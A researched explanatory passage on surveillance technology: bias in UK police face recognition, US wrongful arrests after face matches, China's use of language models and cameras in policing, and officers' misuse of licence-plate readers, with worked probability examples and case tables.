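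The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before it commented. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Cognitec, the software's supplier, responded that police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. This is the supplier's own claim, but it does mean the test was of an old version.

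The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to test the replacement in operational use in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an Idemia algorithm for the Home Office's new matching service. The Home Office has also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces handled the bias.

The main defence is that trained people review every candidate match. The laboratory did not test this step, so its rates cover the matches shown to operators, not how many wrong ones they accept. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, knew of no individual case in which the bias had done harm, but said this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

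## How does a wrong match become a wrongful arrest?

In the United States, police have arrested at least sixteen people after a face search picked out the wrong person. An analyst, a detective, a witness and a judge usually stand between a search result and an arrest, and any of them could catch the mistake. In these cases none of them did, mostly because they all relied on the resemblance the software had found.

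### The case of Christopher Gatlin

In late 2020 two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform outside St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that after months without a suspect, a detective used a still from blurry video of the attack to search more than 250,000 local mugshots. The attacker had his hood up and a surgical mask over part of his face. The program's manual calls for a high-quality picture, but the software returned several names. One was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene.

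Gatlin was in the gallery because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. His public defender, Brooke Lima, objected that the system could return only people police had arrested before, whoever the attacker was.

In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He told them he remembered very little, then pointed to a man other than Gatlin. An officer suggested that he picture the last two candidates in a stocking cap, and Feldman changed his choice to Gatlin. Police had no other evidence. Their complaint stated that Gatlin "has been identified" without explaining how.

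Gatlin could not pay the $75,000 bond. The Post reports that he spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* gives the total as 17 months. In February 2024 a judge watched the body-camera recording of the line-up and threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

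### The analyst's check

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes American police guidelines that call human review of the candidates "arguably the most important" step. In Michigan, a trained state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, went through hundreds of candidates for a man filmed stealing watches from a Detroit shop. She wrongly chose Robert Williams, and later explained under oath how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched.

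The Michigan State Police told the Post they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. But a detective who receives a name from a trained examiner may well assume the hard part of the checking is over.

### Why a line-up adds so little

In a photo line-up, the witness sees the suspect's picture among those of other people, called fillers. The test works when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks, such as a phone record, because an innocent suspect is then no more likely than the fillers to resemble the culprit. A face search removes that protection because it selects people who resemble the culprit.

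The effect on the evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose a suspect has a 25 per cent chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 3, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by 6, raising the chance of guilt to 67 per cent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom they pick 50 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance to 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general an identification is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would be a lookalike. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, said of witnesses shown a lookalike, "Of course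 they're going to pick him."

Adding witnesses protects against a wrong match less than it seems to. Police in Florida defended the arrest of Robert Dillon by saying that two witnesses had picked him, according to Biometric Update, but both would have been responding to the same resemblance the software had found. In the Williams case, the local news site BridgeDetroit reports that the shop employee who picked his photograph had not been present at the theft and was working only from the video, so the employee was repeating the software's comparison.

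Detroit's police chief, James White, blamed the line-up rather than the software for the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in a carjacking case. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* goes further and argues that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like a suspect. Both have a point, since a search is designed to find similar faces. A line-up that follows directly from a search is therefore bad evidence, however accurate the software.

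### What the judge hears

A judge who signs an arrest warrant depends on what the police disclose. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, became a suspect in bank fraud in Maryland after a bank investigator emailed a security picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how the investigator told police in one county about the software but told police in two others only that the woman had been "recognized". Officers compared the photographs by eye and thought they looked alike. They applied for warrants without telling the court about the search, and Williams spent six months in jail.

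In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky addressed this kind of omission. A detective in the town of Florence had allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The judge denied the detective immunity at this stage and let the lawsuit proceed, but the case has not yet gone to trial.

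### The known cases

By January 2025, the Post had counted eight wrongful arrests, and by about April 2026, Yu and Wessler had listed fourteen. Adding two people missing from their list brings the total to sixteen. They are Osorio and a Jacksonville supermarket manager whom Payne (2026) calls Nick in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Deputies wrongly accused Nick of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online.

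The table shows nine of the cases, with a warning sign that police missed or ignored in each.

| Person | Arrest | Warning sign | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprints pointed to another man | $300,000 settlement |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | Witness had not seen the theft | $300,000 settlement |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021 | Lived in Oklahoma; crimes were in Maryland | Six months in jail |
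| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, August 2021 | Witness had a brain injury | 16 or 17 months in jail |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, November 2022 | Warrant came from Louisiana | Nearly a week in jail; $200,000 settlement |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | Eight months pregnant; witnesses described no pregnancy | 11 hours in detention |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | Lived over 300 miles from the crime | Lawsuit |
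| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | Eight inches taller than the suspect | Arrest |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025 | Warrant came from North Dakota | Six months in jail; $10 million lawsuit |

The other five on the ACLU list are Michael Oliver (Detroit, July 2019), Alonzo Sawyer (Maryland, March 2022), Jason Killinger (Reno, September 2023), Javier Lorenzano-Nunez (Phoenix, October 2024) and Beau Burgess (Orlando, August 2025). Most people in the known cases are Black.

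A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500. The Post includes him in its eight cases, but the ACLU leaves him out.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 people without training in face comparison. Each looked at twelve pairs of passport-quality photographs, nine of which showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of these false matches when the pair passed only the loosest threshold, and 21 per cent when it passed the strictest. They also failed to recognise a third of the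 true matches.

A stricter threshold is therefore still worth having, although the fewer errors it leaves are harder for people to spot. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 would fall in the loosest band and 9 in the strictest. At the rates above, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. These figures may understate the errors in police searches, because a police gallery of many millions probably contains closer lookalikes than the 2,087 people in this study, and street footage is worse than passport photographs.

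Police analysts usually know what the algorithm has decided, unlike the reviewers in that study. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants saw either a system's similarity score or only its verdict. Accuracy was the same, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and were over-confident about difficult pairs. No participant did as well as the system alone.

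Other experiments found the same shortfall. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person has an error rate of 10 to 30 per cent on standard tests with unfamiliar faces, and cites earlier work in which people overturned an algorithm's correct decisions and missed its mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the system's help improved accuracy most when people had to hurry, but people tended to follow its label even when it was wrong.

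Trained examiners do better on average. They compare individual features instead of judging the face as a whole, and Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners would have caught more of the errors. But training doesn't remove the machine's influence. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer had put that print at the top of the list. Nobody has measured how often American police analysts pick the wrong face from a real candidate list.

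### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

A shop can act on a wrong match without any analyst, line-up or judge. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of entries, many with poor pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. Staff received a phone alert when the system reported a match.

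In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint against Rite Aid over its face recognition system. It alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission also alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had barely trained its staff and had not tracked false alerts.

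Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years and had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a limited pilot that it had ended years before.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that treated a match as only a lead, never the sole basis for an arrest. Police arrested Woodruff under that policy because a line-up counted as evidence beyond the match.

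The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 closed that gap. Under its terms, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), Detroit police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, or seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They need independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA. In a line-up, they must show the photographs one at a time, and may not use the picture that the search returned or tell the witness about the search.

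The Detroit settlement also requires analysts to disclose the original search picture and any enhanced version, so a defence lawyer could find out if a generative tool had restored the picture. Analysts must record how many other photographs of the named person the gallery held. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that the search could have returned these pictures but did not, which is a reason to doubt the match. A federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

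Detroit police now use face recognition far less than they did in 2020. BridgeDetroit's figures imply that they made 115 search requests that year, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that broke policy in 2025. No wrongful arrest of this kind has become public in Detroit since Woodruff's.

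That is good evidence that the rules discourage searches, but very little evidence that they catch errors. There were three known wrongful arrests in about seven years of searching, so one from nine searches would be unlikely even under the old policy. The department has finished the settlement's audit of its 2017–2023 cases but had not given BridgeDetroit the findings when the site reported on the audit in 2026. The department also has no figures on how many searches led to arrests or convictions, so what is lost by searching less is unknown too.

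### Few errors, out of how many searches?

Supporters of police face recognition searches called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be few if police had run hundreds of thousands of searches. The technology has also helped in serious cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators used it alongside phone locations and social media posts, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

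Nobody knows how many face recognition searches police run, because most American departments don't have to report them and few keep records. The Post identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and 15 of the 23 had made arrests without any other evidence.

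If Detroit police ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, the three wrongful arrests there amount to roughly one for every 230 searches. The true figure could be quite different, because the city had no policy limiting searches before 2019 and may have run many more. Dividing by searches also makes the rate look low, since many searches return nothing useful and so can't lead to an arrest. The share of arrests based on a match that turned out to be wrong would be more informative, but no department has published it.

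The number of wrongful arrests is just as uncertain. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that many people arrested after a face search never learn of it. At the time, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Cases can also surface late. Kimberlee Williams's surfaced almost five years after her arrest.

The known cases are probably those in which the accusation was easiest to disprove. A woman who was visibly pregnant, or a man who lived 300 miles away, can show that police have the wrong person. Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but after eight months he couldn't prove it. Philip Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have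 a criminal record.

A guilty plea usually ends any inquiry into whether the match was right. In Florence, Kentucky, where Osorio was later cleared, the Post found that police had arrested four people on matches without independent corroboration. Three of those cases were still open in January 2025, and the fourth person had pleaded guilty to theft.

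## How does China combine language models with its surveillance network?

The Chinese government publishes no full count of its surveillance cameras, but outside estimates are generally in the hundreds of millions. The cameras belong to many overlapping programmes. For *State of Surveillance* (2020), the online magazine ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020. It judged coordination between the systems "partial at best" and the systems' effectiveness uncertain. According to NetAskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese cyber operations, provincial police forces kept fragmented databases, and a drive to merge them began in 2017 under the label "smart policing".

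Much of the information police hold is text that different offices wrote in different ways. A language model can read it without anyone first standardising its format, and a vision-language model can add written descriptions of camera footage. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy responsible for it. They see AI as a workaround for this, but warn that it may create new weaknesses while removing old ones.

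Officials call the aim "social governance", a broad term for how the state monitors and contains unrest. Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in 2024 that AI could quickly modernise social governance. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a security system in which people and AI work together, including on early warnings, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). State media present the technology as protection. A People's Daily magazine told readers in 2017 that 20 million cameras were protecting them, and the state magazine Beijing Review published *AI-empowered safety* in August 2026.

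### What local police have bought

After a series of violent attacks in public places, the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, told police in 2024 to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. To see what local authorities were buying, Olcott (2026) examined more than a dozen procurement documents for the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*.

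In Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, officials set aside Rmb900,000 (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras and software to detect abnormal behaviour and raise alerts. Police in Datong listed Hikvision cameras trained to recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. Hikvision's distributors bid for these contracts, so the company may not be named as the supplier.

Budgets in 12 of the tenders ranged from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million a district. Analysts estimate that the first generation of cameras, installed from the mid-2010s, cost Rmb300 billion. China has roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts, so if each spent Rmb10 million, the total would be about Rmb28 billion, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the first cameras.

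The upgrade is cheap partly because many authorities aren't replacing their cameras. A Hikvision salesperson said the newer cameras can cost up to three times as much, and some local governments already pay late or not at all. Some authorities replace only the servers that collect the footage, installing computers that can run the models on site, so passers-by would notice no change.

Local processing may also limit the effect of American restrictions on chip exports. Washington has cited China's use of advanced computing for surveillance as one reason for those restrictions, according to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. But Olcott's source says a Chinese company, Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, supplies the chips in Hikvision's cameras. A model inside a camera needs much less computing power than one that analyses a whole city's records, so the restrictions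 probably affect the central systems more.

### What is known to work

A tender is good evidence of what officials wanted, but it doesn't show that a supplier delivered the system or that the software works. In 2024, Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems.

The Yaodu and Datong documents also describe software that detects preset behaviours or features, which older systems could do without a language model. The evidence that police now search footage by typing a request comes from the industry. A Hikvision executive told the Financial Times that police "no longer have to manually review footage". Other executives said that police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, were saving a lot of time, but gave no figures. These claims are plausible because text search is widely available in commercial products.

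Claims about predicting behaviour deserve more doubt. Makers train the new systems to send alerts about crowds forming, people entering restricted areas, and people lingering by a bridge, which may be a sign of suicide risk. Judging why someone has stopped on a bridge is much harder than counting a crowd. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College in California, said the old network was bad at working out the intentions of people whom police were not already watching. The new network would have to infer intentions from a few seconds of video. Tests by Yao and colleagues showed that a small model has difficulty even spotting abnormal events in short clips.

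Some makers promise far more. According to Zhang (2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*), companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". At another fair that September, Tay (2026, *How to catch a baddie*) saw a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Its maker had trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including "suspicious" behaviour. These are sales claims, and several presenters at the conference The New York Times attended acknowledged difficulties.

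Hikvision describes a more modest purpose. It says its products make routine work more efficient where people used to review footage by hand. Olcott also notes that the existing networks have improved road safety and the response to fires and floods.

### Police, courts and prisons

The widest survey of these systems is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. The study tested Chinese and American language models on 200 images likely to trigger censorship. It found signs of censorship in Baidu's Ernie and, to a lesser extent, in GLM, while DeepSeek's results were inconclusive. It also examined a sample of 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and concluded that online censorship still needs people to catch satire and coded speech. Neither part concerns cameras,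 and the study's account of the police, courts and prisons relies on procurement papers, official announcements, state media and academic work.

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, runs a "City Brain" that was connected to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, sought software from Baidu that would spot illegal parking and street vendors in its 2,300 video feeds and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Officials did not specify which crowds should trigger an alarm, so police could use the alarms for protests as well as dangerous crushes.

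Pudong had not announced any use of language models by the time of the study, but Hangzhou had announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could use camera feeds and other sensors to analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. DeepSeek had released the model only in January, so some of these early announcements probably described trials more than finished systems.

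The evidence on courts is better because two academics gained access to Shanghai's 206 System. Built by the Chinese company iFlyTek, it has combined data from police, prosecutors and courts since 2019. Using data from 2018 to 2021, the academics found that its advice on arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy.

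Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and fill in an approval form. Because agreeing with the model takes no extra paperwork, prosecutors have a reason to follow it even when they doubt it. The Supreme People's Court says AI will only assist and never make rulings. In Anhui province, officials report that a similar system cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent, but this doesn't show whether their decisions are correct.

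Prison officials in Fujian province said in March 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" that links facts from prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, the face recognition roll-call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened, which gives prisoners a reason to hide their anger as well as control it.

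Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers both gain by exaggerating, and that some of these capabilities may be marketing. They did not try to check the claims in detail, and describe generative AI in the city systems as at a relatively early stage. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study. Its outside reviewers included Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, whom Olcott also quotes, and Alex Colville, who wrote China Media Project's article on surveillance patents. The main English-language accounts are therefore less independent of one another than they look, although most cite Chinese documents that others can check.

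### What users asked ChatGPT to plan

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but some people there reach it through software that hides their location. When the company bans accounts for misuse, it sometimes publishes what the users asked for. These requests are first-hand evidence of what some users wanted to build, which tenders and press releases can obscure.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote sales pitches for a surveillance tool. The tool would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user also had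 it correct code for the tool. The model most often listed in the code for analyzing posts was Llama 3.1, a small model that the American company Meta lets anyone download.

OpenAI could not verify the claims in the pitches or see whether anyone had deployed the code. It found no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two users with similar plans. One wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. The other, who OpenAI thought was likely connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel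 by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

The user asked only for the proposal, not a working system, so OpenAI could not confirm what technology it would use or whether any Chinese agency has used it. Another user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and a third asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

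A case from June 2026 comes closest to combining video with personal records. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a group of users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for large-scale analysis, and send out risk notices. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The users' terms resembled those of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for.

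These cases can't show how common such projects are. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and it uses them to argue for what it calls democratic AI. In October 2025 it said the activity came from individual users, not from institutions adopting its models on a large scale. OpenAI also can't see what an agency does with a downloaded model on its own computers, and it reported in 2026 that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations favours running models this way.

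### How records become a profile

The core of the warning model for Uyghur travel could work without a language model. Chinese travellers buy train and plane tickets with an identity number, which ordinary database software can look up in police files. Police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics, have a platform with records on 12,000 foreigners, including journalists, students and people marked as "key". Mulko (2026), writing for the Russian news site Vesti, relays this from a New York Times report and does not mention a language model.

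A language model helps process records that have no identity number, such as social media posts, interview notes, descriptions of camera footage and reports from "grid workers", whom local authorities pay to watch over a few streets each. The model reads an item and extracts the person, place, event and tone. Software then assigns the item to someone's file, often using a name, a phone or a face match. Finally, the model summarizes the file or gives the person a risk score.

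Chinese institutions have sought patents on many versions of this process. China Media Project describes one from Henan Songshan Laboratory that would combine social media, government records and video to track groups such as migrant workers and parolees, using language models to automate the monitoring. Guizhou Normal University suggested OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" for predicting incidents from reports of a person's personality and emotional state. These filings describe designs, and it is unclear whether police will use all of them.

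A profile can go wrong when software puts an item in the wrong file. Suppose each item has a 2 per cent chance of belonging to somebody else, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that a file of $n$ items contains at least one stranger's record is

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

which is 18 per cent for 10 items and 64 per cent for 50. The 2 per cent is invented, but the pattern is general. A longer file looks more convincing and is also more likely to contain a mistake. A summary in fluent prose may drop the warning that one sighting came from a weak face match, as in the invented shop theft.

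The identity number prevents most mistakes of this kind in the travel system. The weak point there is the police label, because a booking can be accurate while the reason for calling the traveller high-risk is wrong. Procurement records give an idea of how broad such labels can be. Researchers at the American non-profit C4ADS reviewed more than 346,000 of these records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the terms in use include "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons", people who went abroad and did not return, and an alarm for identifying people who are not Han, China's ethnic majority.

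The rules for scoring people can be crude. A university in Chongqing designed a system to monitor petitioners, who seek redress from officials. It would use cameras and sound sensors to detect heightened emotion where they meet. It would also rate as high-risk anyone who goes more than a year without steady work, posts inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, or stays at home for seven days. A man who lost his job and then broke his leg could meet two of these conditions without being a danger to anyone.

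False alarms are hard to discover. Fujian Police Academy has proposed a system that would warn police when a gathering might become a protest. If the system missed such a gathering, it would review the recordings to improve. It could learn much less from a false alarm, because once officers have dispersed a crowd, nobody can tell what the crowd would have done. The officers' visit may also go on record and count against the same people next time.

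Xinjiang had a system like this before modern language models existed. Early versions of the region's police software, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, misidentified some people or wrongly classed them as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, disputing the common view that it simply makes repression cheaper, faster and more precise. Those weaknesses would matter more if police were penalized for false alarms. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so an officer who acts on a bad profile has little reason to fear that a judge will expose it.

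### What foreign buyers receive

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, says that discussions of China's influence abroad have mostly overlooked the diplomacy of its internal security agencies, which can create opportunities for such sales. There is much less evidence that these exports include language models.

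The clearest plans come from Minzu University in Beijing, where a state laboratory develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. DeepSeek handles these languages badly, and commercial developers have little reason to build models for them because they have few speakers. The laboratory's stated goals include monitoring online opinion in China's minority regions and in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In 2022 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence argued that language barriers were holding back counterterrorism and the analysis of public opinion in neighbouring countries.

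These are research aims. In their account of the Belt and Road work, Ryan and colleagues name Chinese institutes but no foreign police force that has bought such a model. Nobody has published a reliable account of what buyers received or how well it worked. They probably have mostly cameras and recorders with ordinary recognition software. That equipment can include text search, as Hikvision's AcuSeek recorder does. Within China, Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026, according to Zhao (2026), *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*.

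China can also monitor people abroad without selling surveillance technology. The tool in the "Peer Review" pitches would have used public posts, regardless of who governed the country where the protest took place. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes a database at Jinan University in Guangzhou for monitoring overseas Chinese, including semiconductor experts whom the Communist Party hopes to win over.

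The technology moves into China as well as out of it. The code in the "Peer Review" case ran on an American model, and the designers in Guizhou chose another American one. A police force elsewhere could download DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen for free and connect it to cameras from any maker, and this would not appear in any export record.

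## What misuse has been documented outside China?

American and British authorities sometimes have to account for a search to auditors, courts or people who request public records, whereas Chinese police rarely have to account for one to anyone outside the government. The American and British evidence of misuse therefore includes dates, places and outcomes, and it is fullest for licence-plate readers in the United States. These cameras photograph every passing car, and the software logs each search under an officer's account.

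Most of the known cases involve plate readers from Flock Safety, which also sells police the free-text search for people. Plate readers don't recognise faces, but the way officers have used plate searches is a fair guide to how some would use searches for faces or clothing.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm suing two American cities over their license plate readers, keeps the fullest public list of incidents involving the technology, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). It listed 197 incidents up to September 2026, from misread plates to stalking. Many entries on personal misuse are still allegations, and few of the officers have stood trial.

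Some cases involve hundreds or thousands of searches. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly looked up his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times, and now faces 100 felony counts. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) describes an arrest over more than 2,000 alleged searches. According to the Institute for Justice, a Georgia police chief tracked his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. His case is a problem for any safeguard that relies on supervisors.

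The best-documented case comes from Goodyear, Arizona, whose police also make pictures of suspects with ChatGPT. Investigators audited an officer's Flock activity on 21 July 2026 and put him on leave the next day, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The public learned of the case on 11 August, hours after the television station ABC15 (2026) asked Goodyear and 13 other agencies about suspected misuse. Focal News' *Goodyear Officer Resigned After Internal Report Found 36 License Plate Searches* (2026) reports from the internal file that the officer searched for a domestic violence victim's plate 36 times and turned off his body camera during her call for help.

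The officer resigned in September. Police in nearby Glendale ran the criminal inquiry and found insufficient evidence of a crime, as Rossmann (2026) reports in *Goodyear Police Investigation Finds Former Officer Violated Flock Camera Policies*. Goodyear's own inquiry upheld findings that he had abused his authority, been dishonest and broken the body-camera rules, and the chief said he would have fired him.

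Similar conduct can lead to very different outcomes. Several officers in Savannah, Georgia, are charged specifically with misusing a plate reader system. Idaho's attorney general found no crime in a sheriff's hundreds of searches for his wife's car. Florida prosecutors dropped charges against a deputy over 381 searches, according to a WFLA report listed in Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news. In October an officer in Georgetown, Indiana, faced charges over more than 200 alleged misuses (KYMA's *Georgetown, Indiana police officer accused of misusing Flock more than 200 times*, 2026).

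Some flagged searches turn out to be innocent or minor. Police in Surprise, Arizona, cleared an officer two weeks after announcing that an audit had found an anomaly (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*). An officer in Chandler, Arizona, admitted to looking for an older relative with health problems, and resigned.

### What an audit can catch

The Institute for Justice's entries often include how a case surfaced. More than a dozen credit an audit, but victims and reporters uncovered others.

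| Place | Alleged searches | How the case surfaced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niceville, Florida | Another officer and that officer's spouse | Internal audit | Fired; pleaded no contest |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Former fiancée's plate, thousands of times | Reporter's inquiry | Fired |
| Sarasota, Florida | One plate, hundreds of times | Reporter's inquiry | Fired and arrested |
| Winnebago County, Illinois | Former girlfriend and her new partner | Victims sought a protection order | Stalking charge |
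| Menasha, Wisconsin | Former girlfriend | Her complaint | Misconduct charge |
| Berkeley, Illinois | Unspecified | Someone found their own plate on the website HaveIBeenFlocked | Resigned |

Audits favour the discovery of persistent offenders. Suppose an auditor reads one search in every hundred, chosen at random, and always recognises an improper one. The chance of catching an officer who has made $n$ improper searches is

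$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is 1 per cent for a single search, 30 per cent for 36 and over 99 per cent for 500. An officer who looks up a former partner once would almost always escape.

Auditors can't always recognise an improper search, because the log may give no useful reason for it. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, or about 315 searches a day in total. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

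About a quarter of the 197 incidents are dated August 2026, more likely because press reports led agencies to check their logs than because misuse suddenly increased. If so, agencies that haven't checked their logs probably have cases too.

### Searches for immigrants, protesters and critics

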